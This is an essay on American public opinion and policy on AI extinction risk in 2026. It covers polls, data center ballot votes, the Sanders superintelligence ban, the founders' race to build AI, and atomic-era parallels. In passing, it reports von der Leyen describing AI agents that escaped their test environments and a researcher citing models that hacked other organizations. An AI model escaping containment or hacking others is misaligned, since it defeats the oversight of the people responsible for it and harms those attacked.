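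The argument about China also seems to have done badly in the election. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, said that "beat China" had not resonated at all in places where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). That is one lobbyist's impression after a heavy defeat, but she had no obvious reason to talk down her own side's message. Her impression also fits the polls in which most people want to stay ahead of China until they have to weigh that against safety.

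### Geoffrey Miller's prediction

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, wants campaigners to make people ashamed of building AI. In May 2023 he predicted that a moral backlash could slow AI more than the strictest regulation or a formal moratorium. He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI, AI-assisted violence and fear of extinction to trigger it. Once the public saw the work as evil, he argued, researchers would struggle to find partners, friends and landlords. Investors would sell their shares, suppliers would stay away, and laws would become easier to pass, as he thought they had for chemical weapons and human cloning. He considered the backlash fairly likely by 2043.

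He later repeated the argument in a comment under *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, writing that regulation and treaties "aren't enough" and that stigma was campaigners' main power.

In spring 2026, graduates at several American universities booed speakers who mentioned AI, and at the University of Arizona they drowned out former Google CEO Eric Schmidt. According to Xataka's *En Silicon Valley hay trabajadores de las grandes tecnológicas*, a Spanish account of a *Wired* article, some technology workers now hide where they work when dating. One young man at the data company Palantir said a date had called him a devil.

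But he now tells dates that he works in artificial intelligence and leaves out the company's name, apparently because he finds the company more embarrassing than AI. This fits one reader's 2023 objection to Geoffrey Miller that, because AI is such a broad category, people will blame particular companies for particular abuses and spare those that seem responsible.

Criticism has had some effect inside AI companies. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees reacted strongly. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public criticism works because companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. He wants more people to criticize the companies, though his claim that this has a good record is his judgment rather than a measured result.

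Geoffrey Miller's prediction requires the condemnation to cut off money and suppliers. It has cut off neither, though his deadline is still 17 years away. In September 2026 the leading companies were still spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and other infrastructure. Whether stigma does more than law is hard to judge, because Congress has passed no law restricting the development of advanced AI. Public anger did lead to the legal limits on data centers that voters approved in November. This supports his view that anger makes laws easier to pass, but it doesn't show that anger can replace them.

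A partisan split over AI, in either direction, would also make a moratorium harder to pass. At the conservative conference, he described AI developers as traitors to the nation and the faith. One reader warned that if conservatives treated AI as a liberal project, liberals might start to defend it. So far, liberals have instead become more worried about AI.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

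Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would pause advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the safety rules and review process needed to end the pause. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

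Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, have described the AI they want to ban in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds people across most domains.

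On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that Brockman said might count as artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can). Under the summary's definition, the government could plausibly ban a model that people were already using, but voters who support a ban on superintelligence may be thinking of something much further off.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, came very close to stating the all-or-nothing belief. He said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

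After the election, the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams similarly said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids", though he may have meant ordinary harm to children rather than extinction. He asked for federal guardrails, and he was one of the main beneficiaries of Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. McAdams therefore used the two extremes to support ordinary regulation, while the other man had used them to support a ban.

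Opponents of the bill say that China would continue while the United States stopped. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan made a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union and that America could likewise reach an agreement with China. The bill would commit the country to seeking such agreements, but the American pause would begin whether or not one had been reached. Someone who accepts the opponents' argument could therefore reject this bill and still support a joint halt.

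As of December 2, 2026, the bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech that day, but only the president can legally declare one. He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that he is trying to make human survival an issue in the 2028 presidential race, and that newly elected progressives such as Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan support similar proposals.

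A Democratic majority will help him get hearings, but probably not a law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. On September 29 Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth. Less drastic proposals have some support in both parties. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions ten House members, from both parties, who asked their leaders in September to speed up existing bills on AI oversight.

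### Voluntary promises

On the day he made that promise, Trump also signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. As described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that build the most advanced models should:

- monitor what the models can do, during training and in use
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
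- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it as well
- give a committee of the board responsibility for fixing any problems

The accord creates no legal requirements, and none of these steps limits how fast companies can develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing when models had recently hacked other organizations.

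The accord provides some of the independent checking that most Americans say they want, but a company can ignore the auditor's findings without breaking any law. The accord's signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time".

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, has similar weaknesses. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, so the agreement can't do much to reassure anyone worried about a race.

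### Towns vote on data centers

American voters have placed legal limits on data centers, which AI companies need. On November 3, people in ten states voted on 41 local data center measures and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some trackers count as many as 47 measures, but all found that nearly every restriction won. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, 76% and 77% voted for bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Many other measures were milder. Some apply only to centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and some last only 180 days.

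In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on these data center measures, 77% of them for restrictions. The total is far below 1% of usual midterm turnout. Towns where residents already objected to a data center were also more likely to hold a vote, but support for restrictions isn't confined to those towns. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centers.

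These votes are weak evidence of public views on extinction, because the complaints were again mostly about local problems such as electricity prices. Jamil Davis, who organized voters in northern Florida, says in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that they brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Someone could vote for such a limit and still be happy for a company to build the same center in another state and use it to develop superintelligence.

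Local limits on data centers could still slow AI if enough places adopt them, since more powerful systems usually need more computing power. For now, companies can build elsewhere. The National Law Review's advice to developers suggests that existing data centers could become more valuable because they will face less new competition. A statewide moratorium would be harder to avoid, but Maine's governor vetoed one in 2026, and a proposal for Ohio failed to qualify for that year's ballot. Slade and colleagues found that at least 47 winning candidates for Congress, fewer than one in ten members, had supported a federal moratorium on data centers.

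### What the election money bought

Public First and Leading the Future were among the biggest single-issue spenders of the midterms. NDTV Profit gives these totals:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

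Leading the Future had a high success rate partly because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Both networks also did most of their work in the primaries. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. As a result, neither network did much to test its message on the wider electorate.

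Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, so money can't fully explain the result. Leading the Future also lost some support because its victory angered OpenAI's employees and mobilized safety advocates. Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican the group had helped, later supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

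Democrats who campaigned against technology companies did well in November. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler interpreted the results as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. But Democrats won all over the country, including in races where AI hardly came up. An unpopular president's party usually loses seats, so Brown might have won without mentioning data centers.

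### Why majorities haven't become policy

Salience explains part of the gap. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, while Gallup found that hardly anyone names technology as the country's top problem. Both findings can be true because a voter can call many issues major, and the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together. A candidate could satisfy most of those voters by opposing a local data center, without taking a position on superintelligence.

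Political funding has also narrowed voters' options. Leading the Future wants light regulation and Public First wants stricter regulation, but both groups promote AI and get most of their money from people in technology. Neither campaigned for a general halt to AI development. Sanders and some volunteers supported a moratorium, while a network with tens of millions of dollars supported ordinary regulation.

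Money can also shape the details of a law, which few voters follow. According to Wiblin, who was working from a leaked text, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Secretary would have had to prove to a single court that the risk was imminent, and any order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin wasn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would have been enough for an order. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state AI laws.

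Money matters less when people vote on an issue directly. Capital B cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 but still lost nearly everywhere. To block a federal bill, an industry only has to win over enough senators or the president.

The race argument doesn't seem to persuade voters much, but it probably matters more because it persuades Trump, who can veto any bill. When the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, he said he hadn't wanted to do anything because America was leading. As long as he thinks so, even a large majority in favor of a joint halt has no obvious way to get one.

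Distrust of both parties may also contribute, though the evidence is weaker. Leading the Future set up one affiliate to support Democrats and another to support Republicans, so a voter who dislikes the industry can't be sure that either party will oppose it. Sanders cited a poll in which 81% said Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI. People who expect nothing from Washington have little reason to choose a candidate for promising a federal moratorium, but they can still vote against a data center in their own town, because that doesn't require Congress to act.

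## How the belief has moved developers and governments

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have greatly changed how fast AI develops, while voters have so far had little effect. Several of these founders worried about extinction long before most people had heard of the idea, and they responded by building AI. Their conduct is the best evidence that the all-or-nothing belief leads to acceleration, although they are a small and unusual group.

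### DeepMind and its first investors

Shane Legg helped found DeepMind in 2010. A year later he called AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered disease close behind. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was between 5% and 50%, and doubted that anyone had a good estimate.

Legg's belief that such AI was coming had a more hopeful source, a book by Ray Kurzweil that he read around 2001. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that after reading it, he concluded computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades.

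Before DeepMind existed, Legg suggested an organization that would back several promising teams and work on general ideas about safety until one of the teams made serious progress, then concentrate on safety. This resembles Bostrom's later advice to develop superintelligence quickly and pause near the end. But safety researchers were hard to find. DeepMind hired its first around 2013, and he would work on safety only part-time because he feared for his career.

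People who warned about AI also helped DeepMind raise money. Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, met Thiel there and secured his backing. Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind.

According to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Musk bragged about his investment in DeepMind to Larry Page, then the head of Google, and may have prompted Google to buy the company. Musk had also tried to buy it, but Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

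### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that a superhuman AI wouldn't need to hate people to kill them. It could wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without malice. He recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and thought people might not be able to survive such a machine.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015, saying that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn what they might at a successful startup.

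In June, Musk agreed to a plan to create the first general AI, with safety as a leading requirement. Altman also had a letter about regulation in mind, but he wanted to get the laboratory going before releasing it. In a November email that OpenAI later published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The rule would not have limited how fast the laboratory worked.

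In April 2026, Musk told a jury that AI "could kill us all" and that he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator* (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He said that in 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. Musk testified that OpenAI existed because of that insult.

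Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, so he had good reason to stress how noble the mission was. The jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, so the emails are better evidence of what they thought.

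The OpenAI emails largely support Musk's claim that he feared Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers. He worried about more than extinction. According to two of his co-founders, quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he was concerned that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

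In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published emails, warned Musk that giving AI away openly might increase the danger to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the lab could become less open as it got closer to building AI. Neither he nor Musk suggested developing AI more slowly.

### Anthropic and the argument for joining

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety. The company describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. It also argues that safety researchers need to study advanced models. Amodei puts the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, according to the magazine New Humanist.

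Whether such a bet makes sense depends on how much safer the new company would be and how much it would intensify the race. Let r be the extinction risk if a rival finishes first, o the risk if one's own company does, and w the chance that one's own company wins. If the extra competition adds d to the risk, joining makes humanity safer only when

w(r − o) > d.

Suppose a founder thinks a rival would bring a 30% risk if it won and her own company 20%, and gives herself a one-in-four chance of winning. Joining the race would lower the total risk by 2.5 percentage points, not counting any risk added by the extra competition. If the competition would add more than that, she should stay out. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a careful company also pushes its rivals to improve, which would make the added risk smaller or even negative.

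Nobody has measured d, and founders can easily overestimate how careful they are. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, and Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI. New Humanist describes AI leaders as apparently believing that their own superintelligence will save humanity while a rival's will destroy it.

### Warnings that advertise

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The newsletter Smoking Robot quotes him as crediting Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously.

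Altman had an interest in portraying the industry's fiercest critic as partly responsible for it. "More than anyone else" is also hard to believe, because the researchers who made the technology work contributed so much. But the story of Thiel and DeepMind supports part of the claim.

Yudkowsky does not consider any such acceleration an achievement. He has blamed Musk's launch of OpenAI for ending a period when the few groups working on advanced AI were getting along. People who discuss his work online also recall him admitting that he helped bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence and so made things worse by his own standards, though they usually don't quote him. If they remember correctly, he and Altman agree about much of what happened but not about whether it was good.

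Bostrom had described the general problem in a 2011 paper on harmful information. He called it an attention hazard, meaning that drawing attention to a powerful idea can increase the risk even if the idea is already public. If a government talks constantly about defending against viruses, for example, an enemy may conclude that viruses make better weapons than explosives do.

Warnings about AI can attract people with no hostile intent. An investor who hears that AI could overpower humanity also learns that some serious people expect it to be more powerful than any earlier technology. He may believe them about its power but doubt the danger, or think he would handle it better than others. In 2011 Legg thought too few people knew about the risk, but he also feared that once they did, companies and governments might panic and start an arms race.

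People who expect extinction and people who expect paradise agree that AI will transform the world. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that this shared belief is enough to create pressure to be first. They cite the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that the potential gains were so large that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligence before anyone else. Expecting a race can help cause one, because a company that hurries to beat its rivals gives them a reason to hurry too.

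### Whether the race would have happened anyway

Large companies were already competing for AI researchers when OpenAI was only a few months old. In a February 2016 message in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, co-founder Greg Brockman listed what some researchers earned or had been offered. Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Google was paying a third $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.

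Facebook was spending heavily on AI even though its head, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears "hysterical". OpenAI may have pushed some salaries up, since Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers for OpenAI's first recruits. But Facebook and Google would hardly have paid so much if they had seen no commercial value in AI.

Money and computing power also shaped the companies whose founders feared AI. By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realized that building advanced AI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, some people pursue AI because they can't resist the pleasure of discovery, and others for money or power.

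When Patel asked whether DeepMind had sped AI up, Legg said it had, but he thought much of the progress would have come before long anyway. He said that DeepMind had not created ImageNet, the collection of labeled pictures that helped attract investment to the field, and that researchers about to publish an idea often find another team with something very similar.

Founders who brought superintelligence forward by five years could have used up all the time that safety research needed, since the best delay in Bostrom's calculations is often only a few years. But they could also have made superintelligence safer by taking the lead from people who never thought about extinction. One defense of DeepMind and OpenAI is that, without them, hedge funds or more careless technology companies might have led instead.

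Several kinds of evidence could help show how much the warnings mattered:

- Investors' private notes from before they put money into AI might show whether they had learned of its power from people who feared it or from ordinary sales forecasts.
- Teams with no connection to those people, such as some in China, could serve as a rough comparison. If they made the same advances independently within months, the fearful founders changed little. If they were years behind and mostly copied published work, the founders changed a lot.
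- Investment could have jumped after prominent warnings or after technical successes. The two often came close together, so this would be the weakest test.

The emails show that fear influenced the decision to start OpenAI, but they can't show what Google would have done without a rival. Facebook and Google were already spending so much that the warnings seem more likely to have affected when the race began and who led it than whether it happened.

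### Governments that want to be first

On September 19, 2026, a week after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump announced an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) quotes his promise not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. He again called the idea that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026).

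In the same post, Trump wrote that AI might provide up to 25% of the country's economic output and that he intended to stay ahead of China, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump announces 'AI Force' and 'AI czar' to oversee sector*. An attention hazard would produce this kind of response, in which the listener notices AI's power and ignores its danger.

But his policy predates the warnings of September 2026, so they can't have caused it. In January the Department of War published a plan for "military AI dominance", announced in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. In June the White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that agreements with eight leading AI companies had made the American military the "premier AI-enabled fighting force".

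Trump has announced a new military branch called the “AI Force”, but it's unclear what it would do, and it would need approval from Congress. *Trump Announces New “AI Force”* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that within a week people in government and industry were competing to define it. The announcement is better evidence of Trump's attitude than of any actual acceleration in AI development.

Trump also thought "artificial intelligence" undersold the technology, and asked his followers to vote on replacements such as "Supreme Intelligence" (Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekaya askeri dokunuş*). Soldier Systems (2026) reported that by October the Pentagon had a Super Intelligence Office, which aimed for an "SI-First" military. The Pentagon was branding its AI work with the term that Bostrom had used as the title of a book warning about superintelligence. The office supplies soldiers with AI tools and supports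 existing programs, so its name doesn't mean that it is building superintelligence.

### Governments that want to slow down

Three days before Trump's announcement, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the company heads' warnings. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she told the European Parliament, as quoted in Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She planned to invite the leading labs to discuss how Europe could support a slower pace.

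Von der Leyen based her argument mainly on hacking. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she also described AI that helps build its own successors and AI agents that had escaped their test environments. But in the same speech she called for more European computing power and for Europe to have its own AI for national security. ABC News reported that she proposed joint work with Canada and Britain on testing advanced models and on early warnings, whereas Trump wanted to leave AI's harms to existing law.

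The speech suited Europe's position in the AI race. As Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, she argued that Europe could gain the most from AI without developing the most advanced systems itself, by using them in hospitals and factories. Europe would therefore lose little from a slowdown and its companies might have time to catch up, while the United States would risk losing its lead.

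The 2023 CAIS statement warning of extinction had also led UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had no AI industry to protect, to ask for restraint. Less than two weeks after the statement, he proposed steps toward global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that the developers themselves were sounding the alarm loudest.

Each official's conclusion matches the interests of the institution they represent. Trump leads the country that is ahead in AI, von der Leyen speaks for a region that is behind, and Guterres runs an organization that would help oversee any global agreement. These interests may explain their policies better than their beliefs about extinction do. A clearer test would be a country that took the lead and still asked for a halt, or one that fell behind and opposed one.

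### Why insiders and the public respond differently

A founder has some control over how AI turns out. In June 2015 Altman suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. Two years later, other co-founders warned Musk that their plans could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

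People with that much influence can tell themselves that their own decisions will lower the risk of extinction, while an equally frightened voter can lower it only by persuading a government to act.

Founders can also expect a larger share of the gains than most people. OpenAI was worth roughly $730 billion by the time of the trial, according to Roytburg. Founders can be almost sure that some of the promised wealth will reach them, while most Americans doubt that AI's economic gains will benefit everyone. Founders therefore have reason to accept a higher risk than the public would, even if both agree about the danger.

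The belief that someone will build AI regardless also affects founders differently from poll respondents. Altman was asking what he should do if nobody could stop AI. Pollsters who ask about a moratorium are asking whether the government should stop everyone, so respondents don't have to assume that other companies will keep building AI. They can think Altman was right to start OpenAI and still want a law that halts all the companies at once.

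By the same reasoning, a company that builds AI only because others would do it anyway should welcome rules that bind all of them. In his first email to Musk about the project, Altman promised to "aggressively support all regulation". Yet according to New Humanist, four in five Americans supported a California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, and lobbying by OpenAI and others helped defeat it in 2024. OpenAI could answer that one state's law would not restrain China. In September 2026, Altman supported a slower pace, which fits his promise better than the lobbying did.

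The founders' choices also exaggerate how often the belief leads to acceleration, because people who took the warnings seriously and decided that nobody should build superintelligence, as Yudkowsky did, didn't start companies to build it. But a few people can speed up AI, while a moratorium needs governments to agree. Before OpenAI's launch, for example, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

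## What earlier technologies suggest

Atomic energy is the closest precedent for the all-or-nothing belief about AI. In 1945 Americans heard that a new discovery could either wreck civilization or give everyone limitless energy, and some of the scientists who had built the first bombs joined in the warnings. People later heard similar but mostly milder claims about genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

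### Limitless power or a ruined world

Within hours of the news from Hiroshima, newspapers and magazines were predicting atomic cars, medical wonders and endless leisure. *Fallout*, by the historian Paul Boyer (1998), collects many such promises. President Harry Truman told a crowd at a county fair to expect "the happiest world that the sun has ever shone upon" once people understood the atom. In 1947 *Collier's* magazine illustrated an article on atomic medicine with a picture of a formerly paralyzed man smiling as he came out of a mushroom cloud, his empty wheelchair behind him.

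The fears were just as extreme. Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965) is a history of the Manhattan Project scientists who helped build the bomb and campaigned to have it controlled. They warned that other countries would soon have the bomb, that no defense would work against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilization. In 1946 some of them contributed essays to a book called *One World or None*. The chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article with the words "I write this to frighten you."

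The historian of science Spencer Weart found that fantasies of a destroyed planet and of a white city of the future were popular long before anyone discovered nuclear fission. Crease explains in *Nuclear fear revisited* that Weart recognized the plots of these fantasies from much older disaster stories, in which arrogant scientists release powers they can't control, though the bomb itself was real.

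### What Americans wanted in 1946

Most Americans were pleased with the atomic bomb at first. In August 1945, 85% approved of its use against Japan, and Gallup's founder thought people associated the bomb with the end of the war and the prospect of useful energy.

Eberhart (1947) reported on surveys from the following summer, when 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb. Half said they were not at all worried, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only about one in seven of the unworried argued that the bomb posed no threat to the United States, while many of the others said that worrying was useless or was the government's job. A man who earned a dollar a bushel picking apples asked, "So why should I worry about the bomb?" Faith in American science also eased worry, as well over a third of the public expected the country to find a defense before anyone else could build a bomb.

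People were more willing to support international control of atomic energy than these answers suggest. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared 131 poll questions. In the winter of 1945–46, at least 70% of Americans supported the general idea of international control. Early in 1946, a majority accepted it even if the United States had to stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had. Yet at least 60% consistently refused to share the "secret" of the bomb with the United Nations or any other country. Eberhart's respondents overwhelmingly opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb, and most of them took this to mean giving the secret away.

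So Americans wanted an agreement and also wanted to keep their monopoly. As with the AI polls of 2026, their answers depended on what the question mentioned. Journalists could easily miss one of these two wishes. Time's *International Heads Up*, a report from the period, described public opinion as "stridently against" surrendering the American lead.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that many plans for international control began by observing that atomic energy could do great good or great harm. People who heard about both extremes were so often hearing an argument for joint restraint. *The Manhattan Project* traces the official American plan to a March 1946 report, mainly the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Under his plan, an international authority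 would control dangerous atomic work, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

Graham argues that public opinion helped push a reluctant American government into these talks, but that the government never seriously tried to reach an agreement. Baruch told a colleague that they had to continue "until the people generally come to the opinion we have". By October 1947, fewer than 15% of Americans thought the talks had a good chance of success. Public support helped start the negotiations but gave the public little control over what American negotiators offered.

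### How fear came to serve the arms race

The scientists who wanted international control deliberately frightened people, expecting them to demand the abolition of atomic weapons. One told *The New Yorker* that "the preaching of doom" was the only dependable tactic.

Boyer argues that the scientists helped bring about the arms race they dreaded. Once relations with the Soviet Union had collapsed, someone who believed atomic bombs could destroy her city might well conclude her country needed more of them. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the public overwhelmingly supported him. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had taken part in the scientists' campaign, wrote a year later that they had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

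Some Americans were also ready to use the bomb again. In August 1950, soon after the Korean War began, 28% wanted to use it there. A year later, 40% favored using it on military targets and another 10% gave qualified support, though Gallup notes that a change in the question's wording may explain the increase.

If half the public was not worried at all in 1946, the campaign can't have terrified most people, which is a problem for Boyer's explanation. Boyer accepts that Soviet policy and anti-communism mattered too, and Graham's polls suggest that distrust was at least as important as fear. During the later years of the Second World War, nearly half of Americans expected the Soviet Union to cooperate with the United States afterward, but between 1947 and 1949 only a little over a fifth did. Someone who fears a weapon has a reason to want a treaty if they trust the other side, but may prefer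 a bigger arsenal if they don't.

Officials' beliefs about public fear may also have influenced policy. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* describes a strong wave of fear in American society after the Soviet test. According to Graham, officials wrongly expected hysteria, and this expectation was a major reason they enlarged the stockpile and built the hydrogen bomb. If he is right, a government can join a race partly because it overestimates how frightened its citizens are.

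Public hopes for atomic power also helped the arms race. David Lilienthal, the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission, toured high schools and civic meetings promising that it would bring a blessed age. Boyer thinks this kind of publicity muted dissent and drew attention away from the growing number of bombs. People who believed the promises had little reason to object to the commission, which was also making the weapons.

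Still, fear sometimes restrained the people in charge. In an interview for Slate's *What Good Is Fear?* (2017), Weart said that both John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev said privately during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that it could end humanity. The general dread may have helped them settle it peacefully. But leaders who feared nuclear war kept building nuclear weapons, and Weart thinks that fear also increased hostility on both sides and helped American presidents gain power.

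### Electricity too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear plants now provide about a fifth of American electricity, but customers still pay for the amount they use.

Fear is part of the reason. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart*, Weart complains that fear holds back reactors the world needs to limit global warming. High construction costs also mattered. American power companies were already canceling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made many more people afraid of them.

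Meanwhile, the world's nuclear arsenals grew to more than 60,000 warheads by the 1980s. So opposition slowed power stations more than it slowed the far more dangerous weapons. Residents could fight a reactor at local hearings and in court, much as American voters now fight data centers, but they had no similar say over missiles.

### A halt to nuclear tests

The campaign against nuclear testing achieved much more than the one for international control. From 1954, Americans gradually learned that test explosions were spreading radioactive material around the world, including strontium-90, which can cause cancer and was turning up in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a moratorium on tests without signing a treaty. A year later, 77% of Americans wanted it to continue.

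The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on nuclear testing in September 1961, and the United States resumed testing within weeks. But in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. Boyer believes public fear of fallout played a crucial role.

Campaigners had several advantages that the scientists of 1946 had lacked. The tests were already harming children. A mother could oppose the tests without deciding whether her country needed nuclear weapons. Governments could also detect explosions in the air from far away, so the treaty did not require inspectors on Soviet soil. Underground tests were harder to detect, and the treaty still allowed them mainly because governments disagreed about inspections.

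The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. Boyer points out that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier period included a testing moratorium of nearly three years, but weapons development clearly continued.

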